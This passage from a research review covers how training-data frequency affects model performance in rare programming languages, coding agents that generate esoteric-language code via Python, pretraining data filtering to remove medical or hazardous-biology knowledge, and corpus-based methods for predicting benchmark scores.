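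These models were already old when the study appeared in June 2026. The two OpenAI models had training data up to October 2023 and Qwen 2.5 Coder up to March 2024, while Qwen 3's cutoff date is not public. The near-zero scores are therefore for languages that barely existed when most of the models were trained. Newer models may have trained on thousands of Gleam projects, but the study does not show how well they write Gleam.

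### What a few million tokens can teach

Giagnorio and colleagues then gathered the public code and documentation they could find, 28.3 million tokens for Gleam and 13.7 million for MoonBit. They removed files that overlapped with the test problems and compared several ways of using the rest. The table shows the success rates on McEval-Hard for versions of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Coder.

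| Method | Gleam | MoonBit |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Five similar examples in the prompt | 1.3% | 5.8% |
| Relevant documentation in the prompt | 0.9% | 7.1% |
| A manual written for these problems | 1.8% | 6.6% |
| Training on described functions | 3.0% | 10.9% |
| Further pretraining on all the text | 12.5% | 25.9% |
| Further pretraining plus instruction weights | 26.1% | 32.6% |

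Further pretraining went through the text five times. It started from the base model, the version that had not yet learned to follow instructions. To restore that ability cheaply, the team used arithmetic on the models' parameters:

new model = further-trained base + (instruction model − original base)

The difference in brackets is the change Qwen's developers made to the base model by training it on instructions. Adding this change to the further-trained model doubled the Gleam score on the hard problems.

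With 13.7 million tokens of MoonBit, the model reached 32.6%, almost the same as the 33.0% that the standard version of Qwen 2.5 Coder scored in Racket. A model that can already program apparently needs little text to learn another conventional language. It would probably learn less from the same tokens if they were scattered through a 22-trillion-token corpus, where they would make up less than a millionth of the text.

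The amount of text also doesn't explain why results were better for MoonBit than for Gleam, since MoonBit had half as much. MoonBit's designers meant it to be easy for AI models to use, and the research team collected about six times as much documentation for it as for Gleam. Either could have helped, but two languages are too few to tell.

The manual is a useful comparison because the team wrote it with the test problems in view and it covered everything needed to solve them. On the simpler problem sets, the model did nearly as well with the manual as it did after training on described functions, but the manual helped little on the hard ones. Reading the rules of an unfamiliar language in the prompt did not replace training, at least for a model that had to answer in one attempt without running its code.

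### Languages designed to be strange

Some languages exist mainly as jokes or puzzles. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, wrote 80 programming problems, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing sequence in a list, and asked five models to solve them in Python, JavaScript and five of these odd languages:

- Brainfuck has eight symbols, which move a pointer along a row of memory cells, change the number in a cell, repeat a step, or read and print characters.
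- Befunge-98 lays a program out on a grid, and the computer can move through it in any of four directions.
- Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks.
- Unlambda builds everything by combining a few basic functions.
- Shakespeare programs look like plays, and the characters' dialogue does the calculating.

GitHub has 684,596 projects tagged "Python", 2,028 tagged "Brainfuck" and 11 tagged "Shakespeare". Python is thus about 340 times as common as Brainfuck and 62,000 times as common as Shakespeare.

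The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and in JavaScript. In the five esoteric languages, the best result came from GPT-5.4, which solved nine problems (11.2%) in Befunge-98. The model had the language's documentation and up to five attempts, and it received the interpreter's output after each one. No model solved any problem outside the 20 easiest in any of the five languages. Including three solved examples in the prompt raised scores by an average of 0.8 points.

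Within this group, more tagged projects did not mean higher scores. Models did best in Befunge-98, which has only 86 tagged projects, and solved no problems in Whitespace, which has 125. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70% to 100% of GPT-5.4's programs could not start, and Sharma and Chopra attribute these failures to the extreme rarity of the languages. But Befunge-98 is rarer than Whitespace, and most of GPT-5.4's programs in it did start.

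The models may also have scored zero on Whitespace partly because they kept adding visible characters, such as an English introduction or formatting marks, despite explicit instructions not to. The test's interpreter rejected any program that contained these characters.

### Rare or just difficult?

These languages are hard as well as rare. Even an experienced Python programmer would struggle to add two large numbers in Brainfuck. Each cell holds a number from 0 to 255, and numbers typed by a user arrive one character at a time. The program therefore has to read the digits, store them in separate cells, add them with carrying and turn the result back into characters, without named variables.

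Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that the languages are difficult by design but argue that difficulty alone cannot explain the collapse. They note that AI systems have solved olympiad mathematics problems and open research problems, and that models write Rust well although it has less public code than Python. The mathematical examples do not answer the objection, because a solution that is hard to find can still be easy to write down, whereas the hard part in Brainfuck is often writing down an obvious solution. Rust is a better comparison for rarity, but it is a conventional language with plenty of code.

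Gleam and MoonBit are stronger evidence that rarity matters, because models failed at them even though both languages resemble popular ones. To separate the effect of rarity from that of difficulty, researchers would have to invent a language of known difficulty and vary how much of it a model sees in training. Sharma and Chopra agree that a causal claim needs such an experiment.

### Agents that write programs to write programs

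A few months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested AI agents on the same kind of problems. An agent could edit files, run code without limit and keep its files from one problem to the next. It had a short guide to the language and could submit up to three answers per problem to hidden tests. The team left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow.

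The table shows how many of the 80 problems each agent solved. For comparison, the second column gives GPT-5.4's best result in EsoLang-Bench, where it had no workspace. GPT-5.4 ran at its highest effort setting in both studies.

| Language | GPT-5.4, no workspace | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 5 | 79 | 64 | 12 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
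| Befunge-98 | 9 | 80 | 64 | 64 | 11 | 4 | 5 |
| Whitespace | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 71 | 65 | 25 |
| Shakespeare | 2 | 80 | 70 | 56 | 17 | 6 | 2 |
| Average | 5% | 99.7% | 86.9% | 66.3% | 32.5% | 24.7% | 11.3% |

The strongest agents mostly wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck and Befunge-98 code, rather than writing the code themselves. Opus 4.6 wrote its first three Brainfuck programs by hand. The fourth problem was to add two whole numbers, and its handwritten program of 1,884 characters failed. It then built a small Python library that tracked the pointer's position and named memory cells. To move the pointer from cell 3 to cell 7, for example, such a library outputs four ">" symbols. Larger functions built on these steps could copy a number, compare two digits or carry a 1. The resulting Brainfuck program had 24,500 characters and passed every test, and Opus 4.6 kept using the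 library for later problems.

Nobody had told the agents to do this. GPT-6 Astra later broke the Enigma message by writing programs too, but the agents had to write the answer itself in the unfamiliar language.

### Removing the method and sharing it

To test how much the Python programs mattered, Sharma and colleagues made the two strongest agents write Brainfuck directly. GPT-5.4 fell from 79 solved problems to 29, and Opus 4.6 from 64 to 27. This restriction also took away the agents' command line, so some of the drop may come from losing its other uses. GPT-5.4 still solved far more than the 5 problems it had solved without a workspace, perhaps because it could revise a program over many steps.

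Python itself was not essential. When the team required JavaScript instead, GPT-5.4 solved 77 Brainfuck problems and Opus 4.6 solved 63. With Rust, they solved 79 and 55.

The team then tried to teach the method to weaker agents. One version of the prompt described the method in detail, including how to lay out memory and what to test. Another added working code, taken mostly from Opus 4.6's sessions, but no solutions to the problems. For Brainfuck, the code was a library for generating programs, and for Befunge-98 it was a simulator for checking them. The table shows problems solved out of 80.

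| Agent | Language | No help | Written advice | Advice and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini could evidently use the method once someone had built the tools, but they could not build good enough tools from a description. Haiku 4.5 could do neither. It stayed near zero however many interpreter runs it was allowed, while Opus 4.6 improved as the limit rose.

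### What the counts predicted

The number of repositories in a language predicted fairly well how models did when writing code directly. They were best in Python, weaker in Racket and nearly unable to write Gleam, MoonBit and the odd languages. The number of repositories did not predict what a strong agent could do. With a workspace, GPT-5.4 solved 319 of 320 problems in four languages that are extremely rare on the web, compared with 16 without one.

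The amount of public code also didn't predict which of the four languages would be hardest. Brainfuck is the most common of them, yet it was the hardest, or tied for hardest, for five of the six agents. Whitespace was the easiest, or tied for easiest, for all six. It works like a simple assembly language, and a short Python program can turn its instructions into spaces and tabs. Difficulty seems to have depended more on how easily a program can generate the language than on how much of its code is online.

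The size of the gap between languages also depends on what researchers count. Python is about 340 times as common as Brainfuck by project tags, but Sharma and colleagues put the ratio at about 100,000 by number of files in a public collection of code. A formula fitted to one count would give very different forecasts if applied to the other.

Frequency still matters indirectly, because the agents solved the problems by working in languages with a lot of public code. A forecast for an agent would therefore have to consider how common the target language is, how well the agent writes Python, and whether it can build and debug its own tools. Ordinary coding tests are a poor guide to how well an agent will do in the odd languages. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python projects, all six agents scored between 73% and 80%. Kimi K2.5 scored 77% there but 11% in the odd languages.

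The result has limits. The models' developers do not disclose their training data, so the agents may have practiced on such languages in post-training. The problems were also short, and the agents could check their work with an interpreter. Programmers need code that they can change as well as code that passes tests. A colleague who had to change a 24,500-character Brainfuck program would want the Python that produced it. Code in a company's own language has to be readable and fit in with existing software. Gleam and MoonBit would be a more realistic trial because both have compilers and documentation that an agent could use. Giagnorio and colleagues gave their models neither a compiler nor a second attempt, so the scores of 0% to 1% do not show what an agent could do in those languages.

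## Taking a subject out of the training data

Brainfuck is both rare on the web and hard to write, so a model could fail at it for either reason. Removing a subject from the corpus and training a new model avoids this problem, because the subject stays equally hard and only the amount of text about it changes. Kandpal and colleagues did this with the documents relevant to individual trivia questions, and several teams have since done it with whole subjects. Most of these teams want to keep models from learning things that people could misuse, but their experiments also give causal evidence of how much competence in a subject depends on text about it.

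### Filtering documents and filtering tokens

A filter first has to find the text that belongs to the subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, wanted to remove biology related to biological weapons. Their document filter worked as follows:

1. A language model read thousands of papers on the subject and listed technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text.
2. A program searched every document in the corpus for these terms. About 92% of documents had too few of them to raise suspicion and stayed in.
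3. A classifier, a small model trained on about 198,000 labeled documents, estimated how likely each remaining document was to belong to the subject. Documents above a threshold were dropped and the others kept.

The team also tried a stricter version that skipped the third step and dropped every document the search had flagged. Even the full procedure added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

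Document filtering is imprecise because it discards a whole page over a few paragraphs and keeps a page that mentions the subject once. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured this problem in a corpus of educational web pages, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their document classifier flagged 18% of the pages as medical, but only half of the tokens on those pages were medical. Only about 23% of all pages contained no medical tokens.

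They therefore also filtered individual tokens. To label them, they used a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into features, and picked 600 features that respond to medical content. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then extended the label to neighboring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. Labeling this way was too slow for a whole corpus, so they trained a much smaller classifier on a labeled sample. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, which helps it distinguish a medical virus from a computer virus.

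Rathi and Radford treated the marked tokens in two ways. In loss masking, the model still reads them, but training ignores how well it predicts them. In removal, training ignores those predictions too, and a placeholder replaces each marked token so that the model can't read the original. Both methods keep the rest of the page.

### A model without medicine

Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and expressed the damage as lost compute:

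slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on medical text

With document filtering, the largest model predicted medical articles only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a 30th of the compute. With token removal, the fraction was less than a 7,000th. If data grows in proportion to model size, as it did in these runs, an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the compute would have about 22 million parameters. This is smaller than any model in the comparison, so the 7,000 figure probably depends on extrapolation.

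The filtered models scored near chance on Indian medical entrance exam questions and on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Their performance did not noticeably decline in subjects far from medicine. According to a judge model, token filtering made free-form answers to health questions at least 10 times less correct, while document filtering reduced correctness less. When asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with loss masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all the filtered models discussed low temperatures.

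### Why larger models lose more

The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filtering. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend from 50 million to 5 billion parameters when they withheld text on cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They suspect that a small model improves on any subject mostly by learning how language works in general, which it can learn from other text. A larger model has already learned that, so its further improvement depends more on details found only in text about the subject.

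A similar trend appears outside human language. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models that predict the building blocks of proteins instead of words, and left viral proteins out of the training data. As unfiltered models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, they got better at predicting the effects of mutations. Filtered models achieved 99% of this improvement on non-viral proteins but only 36% on viral ones.

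### Hazardous biology

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The strict filter removed 8.4% of documents from the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% from a final stage of 50 billion tokens. A milder version used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 5.0% of documents.

The researchers used four-option multiple-choice questions to test knowledge that is a proxy for dangerous knowledge. In a second version, they presented the options separately and checked which one the model gave the highest probability. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

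| Test | No filter | Strict filter | Milder filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard-related biology, options shown | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Hazard-related biology, options scored separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physical situations) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

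The filtered models fell to about chance when the options were scored separately, but stayed 9 or 10 points above chance when they could compare the options. Some of that advantage may come from skill at multiple-choice tests rather than knowledge of biology. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original test. The team had dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone, but some clues may remain.

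*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, reports a smaller effect. Filtering out documents on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons lowered accuracy on hazard-related questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, where chance is 25%. That is a third of the model's margin over chance, but the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, so the test had little room to show a loss.

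### The cost to related subjects

Most of the unintended harm from filtering falls on neighboring subjects. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter mainly hurt performance in ordinary chemistry and biology. In Rathi and Radford's tests, token filtering slightly lowered biology scores. However, when they compared filters that reduced medical performance equally, token filtering hurt biology less than document filtering did, because it kept the useful parts of pages with mixed content.

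What a model loses also depends on how researchers define the subject they remove. Rathi and Radford based their definition of medicine largely on the topics in their medical tests. It included human physiology and virology but left out psychology, public health and pregnancy. A model trained without the text they classed as medical could therefore still learn a good deal about health.

### How much the leftover text matters

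No filter catches everything. Rathi and Radford simulated a worse classifier by randomly switching labels between medical and non-medical. The first few added errors made filtering much less effective, and further errors did less and less additional damage. A poor classifier can still work if researchers lower its threshold so that it flags almost all medical text, but it then removes much ordinary text too, and the model needs more training to make up for the loss. Filtering also has to start early. Delaying it until 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective.

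Roland and colleagues tested a much larger leak by labeling only half of their training data, so the filter missed about half of the text on the target subjects. Their 800-million-parameter models still predicted text on those subjects as well as an unfiltered model does after 85% of its training. Halving the text on a subject therefore had little effect, as expected if performance depends on the logarithm of the amount of data.

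Removing nearly all of a subject's text has a larger effect, though still a smaller one than may be expected. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a corpus that kept only 3% of the usual text about Rust. It predicted Rust terms correctly 52% of the time, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model at the same loss on other text. Of the Rust functions the filtered model wrote, 18% compiled, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. The filtered model could draw on both the remaining Rust text and other programming languages, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

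When the team restored the missing text, the model closed half the gap in term accuracy with 2.1% of the tokens the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same level from scratch. The MoonBit experiment had a similar result.

Marosi and Antal also derived a formula for partial removal. The odds of a correct answer are its probability divided by the probability of a wrong one. If a model is trained to predict only a fraction *f* of the examples of a skill, then

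odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0)

Here odds(1) is the odds of a correct answer from a model trained on all the examples, and odds(0) is the odds from a model trained on none, where both models have the same loss on other text. Suppose the first model is right 90% of the time, which gives odds of 9, and the second is right a third of the time, which gives odds of 0.5. A model trained on a tenth of the examples then has odds of 0.9 + 0.45 = 1.35 and is right 57% of the time. The first tenth of the examples raises accuracy by 24 percentage points, and the other nine-tenths raise it by only 33.

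The formula closely matched results for one chess skill and came fairly close for country capitals in a 7-billion-parameter model. It fitted several other skills much less well, including closing brackets in the right order.

Rathi and Radford warn that the trend toward more effective filtering in larger models might reverse if very capable models can learn a subject from the few examples that filters miss. None of these language-model experiments used a model larger than about 7 billion parameters.

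### Knowledge, capability and behavior

A model that has never learned a subject can still use information about it when that information is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper, and their filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. The models lacked the facts but could still read a scientific text and get the answer from it, so filtering offers much less protection when a model can search for the information.

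Rathi and Radford draw a related distinction between tokens that contain medical knowledge, which their classifier identifies, and tokens that make a model better at medicine, which an ideal filter would remove. A document can help a model answer a question without containing the answer, as Ruis and colleagues found for arithmetic, and a filter based on a subject's vocabulary would leave many such documents in. For medicine, Rathi and Radford's results suggest that filtering out knowledge was a good approximation of the ideal filter.

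In chess, models can learn much of how to respond to a check, an attack on the king, without seeing one in training. Marosi and Antal trained models only on games without checks, then tested them on positions with a check, which a player must answer at once. Among the legal replies, the models gave the top rank to the move the player chose in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained normally. They were worse at telling legal moves from illegal ones. In one test, each pair of positions offered the same two moves, but the move that was legal in one position was illegal in the other. The models ranked the legal move higher in both positions in 65% to 78% of pairs, compared with 93% to 97% for models trained normally. They had learned what a good move looks like from games without checks, but had only partly learned which moves a check forbids.

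O'Brien and colleagues make a different distinction, between knowledge and propensities such as writing toxic text or going along with harmful requests. Earlier attempts to filter out toxic text had mixed results and sometimes made models easier to misuse. The team hypothesizes that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, whereas a propensity requires no precise knowledge and can persist without those documents.

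According to *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, removing the 10% of 25,000 post-training documents that seemed most responsible for a behavior worked no better than removing 10% at random. The behavior may have been spread across too many documents to filter out, or the ranking methods may have picked the wrong ones.

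## Predicting scores from the corpus before any test is run

Removing a subject from the corpus lowers a model's scores on that subject, but the researchers who tried this learned by how much only after training and testing the models. Training costs far more than testing, so a developer choosing between two corpora would like to know before training which one will produce the better model and how much better it will be.

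Two existing formulas partly predict performance before testing. Smith and colleagues predict the quality of scholarly references from model size and the number of papers on a topic, and ATLAS predicts the loss on untried mixtures of languages. Other methods search the corpus for the words and facts in a particular test.

### Matching the vocabulary of a test

If a science test often uses the words "organism" and "energy", a corpus in which these words are common should prepare a model for it better than one in which they are rare. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* measures this match with unigram cross-entropy, or UCE, where "unigram" means a single word:

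UCE = −Σ Q(w) × log₂ P(w)

Q(w) is a word's share of all the words in the test, P(w) is its share of all the words in the corpus, and the sum covers every word in the test. The result is in bits, and a lower value means a closer match. It equals the average loss of a model that ignores context and assigns each word a probability equal to its frequency in the corpus.

Suppose a test consists of only two words, "organism" and "energy", which appear equally often. In corpus A, each is one word in every 1,024. In corpus B, "energy" is one word in every 256 and "organism" is one in every 16,384.

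- UCE for corpus A = ½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10 bits
- UCE for corpus B = ½ × 8 + ½ × 14 = 11 bits

Corpus A is the better match because "organism" is so rare in corpus B, even though B contains the two words about twice as often in total. Real corpora showed a similar pattern. Nearly all the test words occurred in every corpus, but fewer of them were rare in the corpora that led to higher scores.

The team trained models of 3.4 billion parameters, each on 60 billion tokens from one of three web collections (C4, DCLM or FineWeb-Edu). On all eight tests in the main comparison, ranking the corpora by UCE gave the same order as ranking them by accuracy. FineWeb-Edu, which favors educational pages, came first on four tests of mostly scientific knowledge (ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ and OpenBookQA). DCLM came first on two tests about everyday situations (SocialIQA and SWAG). C4 came first on HellaSwag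 and PIQA, although developers generally consider the two newer collections to be of higher quality.

The evidence is weaker than the number of tests suggests because there were so few corpora. The team also trained 16 smaller models on random samples from four corpora, but samples from the same corpus had almost the same UCE and similar scores, so each test was still, in effect, comparing only four corpora.

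A corpus that contains the test questions would have both a low UCE and a high score. To check for this, the team searched samples of each corpus for 13-word sequences from the tests. Almost no SWAG or SocialIQA questions had a match, so copying is unlikely to explain those results. Copying could still explain the SciQ results, since about 5% of its questions had a match in FineWeb-Edu, the corpus with the highest score on that test.

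### Changing the match within one corpus

To reduce the other differences between corpora, the team also selected documents from a single corpus. They calculated how removing each document would change the UCE against seven tests combined. They then kept the best 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of documents and trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 70 billion tokens from each selection and from the full corpus. They repeated every run three times.

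With DCLM, each stricter selection lowered the UCE and raised average accuracy on the seven tests. The correlation between UCE and accuracy was −0.997, and accuracy rose by about 14 percentage points for each bit that UCE fell. Four other tests, which were not used in the selection, showed no such trend.

This is good evidence that a developer can raise scores on a test by choosing text that resembles it. It is weaker evidence that a developer can forecast scores, because the correlation rests on five selections and the team fitted the line after it had the scores. Documents that share a test's words also tend to share its subjects and style, so vocabulary may not be what matters most.

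The slope also changed from one corpus to another. With FineWeb-Edu, keeping the best 20% of documents lowered the UCE from 11.32 to 10.93 bits. At DCLM's slope of 14 points per bit, accuracy should have risen by about 5.5 points, but it rose by only 2.7, from 59.1% to 61.9%.

UCE doesn't account for model size either. The strictest selection from DCLM has a UCE of 10.92 bits whatever model trains on it, but models trained on it averaged 62.5% accuracy at 1.3 billion parameters and 66.3% at 3.3 billion. UCE can suggest which corpus is better for a test, but predicting a score also requires results from models of a similar size.

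### What word counts leave out

UCE ignores word order, so it can't distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". It also can't show whether Dante and Florence appear in the same documents. The team found that it ranked the corpora incorrectly on tests of grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English.

Prediction worked mostly on multiple-choice tests, where the option the model assigned the highest probability counted as its answer, so familiarity with the words could raise scores directly. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* leaves open whether vocabulary matters as much after post-training, when models usually write out their answers.

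One trial used a much larger model, with 30 billion parameters. Before the final stage of pretraining, it scored 71.2% on MMLU, a test of exam questions in many subjects. It reached 75.6% after about 2 trillion more tokens of the full training mixture, and 74.3% after only 200 billion when the UCE filter chose the web pages. The trial didn't include a random selection of the same size, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the filter.

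The team also used UCE to choose a model for each prompt. Some systems speed up a large model by having a small one draft the next few tokens, which the large model then checks. The team trained three small models on mathematics, code and science, and gave each prompt to the one whose training text had the lowest UCE for it. Compared with using a single general-purpose drafter, this raised the average length of accepted drafts slightly, from 1.534 to 1.550 tokens, and increased the speed gain over the large model alone from 50% to 55%.

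### Predicting which facts a model knows

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Scaling*, tried to predict accuracy on factual questions. They started, like Kandpal and colleagues, from the number of documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. They then corrected for how common each of the two is on its own. The word "Apple", for instance, appears in many documents that have nothing to do with the location of the company's headquarters, which should make that fact harder to learn. Their measure, Size-dependent Mutual Information or SMI, also includes the size of the model:

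I = P(s, o) × log₂ [P(s, o) / (P(s) × P(o))]

SMI = MI^(1 + 1/log₂ Φ)

P(s) is the share of documents that mention the subject, P(o) is the share that mention the answer, and P(s, o) is the share that mention both. The part after the multiplication sign is the pointwise mutual information that Qu and Xie used for pairs of objects in pictures. MI is the logarithm of I, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and Φ is the number of parameters.

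The team tested 24 models, from 14 million to 176 billion parameters, on 12,671 facts of 15 kinds. They phrased the question about each fact in 20 ways and collected 20 answers to each phrasing, so a model's accuracy on a fact is the share of its 400 answers that were correct. They then fitted a straight line between SMI and accuracy.

The table compares SMI with the simpler count of documents that mention both items. The error is the typical gap between predicted and actual accuracy on a single fact, measured as root mean squared error in percentage points.

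| Model | R², simple count | R², SMI | Error, simple count | Error, SMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 14 million parameters | 0.24 | 0.38 | 26 | 27 |
| BLOOM, 1.1 billion | 0.58 | 0.72 | 30 | 28 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 0.63 | 0.87 | 30 | 28 |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 0.60 | 0.86 | 30 | 27 |
| BLOOM, 176 billion | 0.64 | 0.77 | 27 | 25 |

The October 2025 version reports an R² above 0.7 for every model with more than a billion parameters. These values describe averages over groups of facts with similar SMI, and predictions for single facts are much less accurate. For GPT-J, the R² rose from 0.63 to 0.87, but the error on a single fact fell only from 30 points to 28. Even the largest BLOOM model answered less than 20% of the questions correctly on average, so the typical error is larger than the average score.

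Adding model size hardly changes the measure. For a fact with an MI of 0.5, SMI is 0.486 for the smallest model and 0.491 for the largest, although the largest scores far higher. Including size raised the R² by at most 0.005. The differences between models come from the lines, which the team fitted separately to each model's scores. Jiang and colleagues present SMI as a way to estimate knowledge before training, but in these tests the final step used the scores it was meant to predict.

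Two of the team's examples show that the number of passages mentioning both a subject and its answer can be a poor predictor for a single fact. A model completed "The headquarters of Csepel SC is in" with "Budapest" 66% of the time, although this Hungarian sports club and the city appeared together in only 172 passages. It completed "Paris is located in" with "Europe" only 4% of the time, although the two appeared together in 3.8 million passages. The model probably answered "France", which is true but did not count as correct.

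Even at the highest SMI, four of the largest models reached only 53% to 63% accuracy. The team sees this as evidence that pretraining alone can give a model only so much factual knowledge. Strict grading of answers such as "France" could produce a similar ceiling.

### Predicting when a model learns a fact

*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* predicts when in training a model learns a fact. For each fact, it compares the correct answer with one wrong alternative, such as "Paris" with "Lyon" after "The capital of France is". The method calculates from the corpus how much more common "Paris" is than "Lyon" overall, after "is", and after "France is". From these three differences, it predicts the training step after which the model will consistently give the correct answer a clearly higher probability than the alternative.

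The table shows results for three Pythia models on facts that had played no part in fitting the method.

| Parameters | New facts | Correctly predicted whether the fact was learned | Median error in timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 178 | 79% | factor of 1.7 |
| 160 million | 178 | 85% | factor of 1.9 |
| 410 million | 300 | 81% | factor of 1.9 |

The median error was a factor of 1.9, so when the predicted step is 10,000, about half of such facts will be learned between steps 5,300 and 19,000. These predictions were better than predicting the same time for every fact. However, giving "Paris" a higher probability than "Lyon" is easier than answering the question, because the model could still give a third city a higher probability than either.

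The method also needs some test results in advance. For each model size, it was fitted to the progress that models of that size had made on an earlier set of facts. The results therefore show that it works for new facts, but not that it would work for a new model size or a different corpus.

Short word sequences also miss some of the evidence that a model learns from. In a controlled experiment with an artificial language, models could learn some facts from short sequences, but had to combine clues over a longer stretch of text to learn otherwise identical facts. They took about 4.3 times as many training steps to begin learning the second kind. In a further experiment with three model designs and two artificial languages, the second kind took 1.75 to 2.86 times as many steps to learn, even with the same number of exposures. Two facts that occur equally often can therefore take different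 amounts of training, depending on how the text presents them.

### Comparing models that already exist

Researchers can also look for patterns across models that others have trained. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, gathered 92 open models and predicted their test scores from model size, amount of training data, design choices and the composition of the corpus, such as the share of program code. These predictions were 3% to 28% better, depending on the test, than predictions from size and amount of data alone. The analysis also suggested that a corpus with 15% to 25% code gives a reasonable balance between performance on language tasks and programming.

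This approach covers many more models than a research group could train itself. But developers who choose their data carefully probably make other careful choices, so a regression can overestimate the corpus's effect. The optimal share of code is best treated as a starting point for an experiment.

A corpus count is also more useful for some tasks than for others. In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Antoniades, Wang and colleagues (2024) counted pairs of related phrases in the Pile, one from the question and one from the answer. For translation, a pair might be a French phrase and its English equivalent. They then checked how closely these counts matched the probabilities that Pythia models assigned to answers.

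The link was strongest for factual questions, and it grew stronger in larger models only for those questions. In translation and mathematical reasoning, larger models did better while producing more phrases that did not match the corpus. This fits the finding by Ruis and colleagues that worked procedures help a model reason even when the numbers are different. A forecast based on matching phrases is therefore likely to work better for trivia than for mathematics.

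### Training small models first

In a pilot run, the developer trains a small model on each candidate corpus and tests it, so they don't have to decide what to count in the corpus. The developer assumes that the corpus that works best for the small models will also work best for a large one.

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *DataDecide*. They trained models of many sizes on 25 corpora and tried to predict which of two corpora would give the better model at 1 billion parameters. Comparing models of 150 million parameters identified the better corpus in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Eight methods that fitted scaling laws to several small models did no better for the same computation.

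Small models often score near chance on difficult tests, which hides any difference between their corpora. The team had more success with proxy metrics, which are finer measures that stand in for accuracy. One is the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer, which can rise before accuracy does. With these metrics, the team could predict more than 80% of comparisons between corpora on several tests, including MMLU and HellaSwag, using 0.01% of the computation needed for the larger models.

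The target models were still small by current standards, and a corpus that suits a model with 1 billion parameters may not suit one with 100 billion. Huang and colleagues found that small models learn rare material poorly, so a pilot run could undervalue a corpus whose main advantage is its many rare facts.

Loss can also serve as a proxy for factual knowledge, at least between small models trained on the same text. When *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* compared Pythia models of 70 million and 160 million parameters at the same loss, the number of facts they had learned out of 300 typically differed by only 2.1. The difference was about three times as large at the same training step. If this held for larger models, a developer could predict the loss with a scaling law and use it to estimate how many facts the model would know, though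 not which ones.

### Turning counts into scores

A count becomes a predicted score only through calibration, which means fitting a formula to the results of models that someone has already tested. Each of the methods depends on such results in some way:

| Method | What it predicts | Accuracy of the prediction | Test results needed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | Which corpus suits a test best | Correct order on eight tests with three corpora | None for the order; for scores, results from similar models and corpora |
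| SMI | Accuracy on a fact | Typical error of 25 to 29 points | The model's own scores, as tested |
| Short word sequences | When a model learns a fact | Typical error of a factor of 1.7 to 1.9 | Progress of same-size models on other facts |
| Regression on released models | Test scores | 3% to 28% better than size and amount of data alone | Scores of 92 models |
| Pilot runs | The better of two corpora | About 80% of pairs | Scores of a small model for each corpus |

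UCE comes closest to working without any test results, because a developer can use it to rank corpora without fitting anything. But the reason to trust the ranking is that it matched the scores of tested models. Testing also revealed the failures on grammar and arithmetic, which a developer could not have predicted from the UCE values alone.

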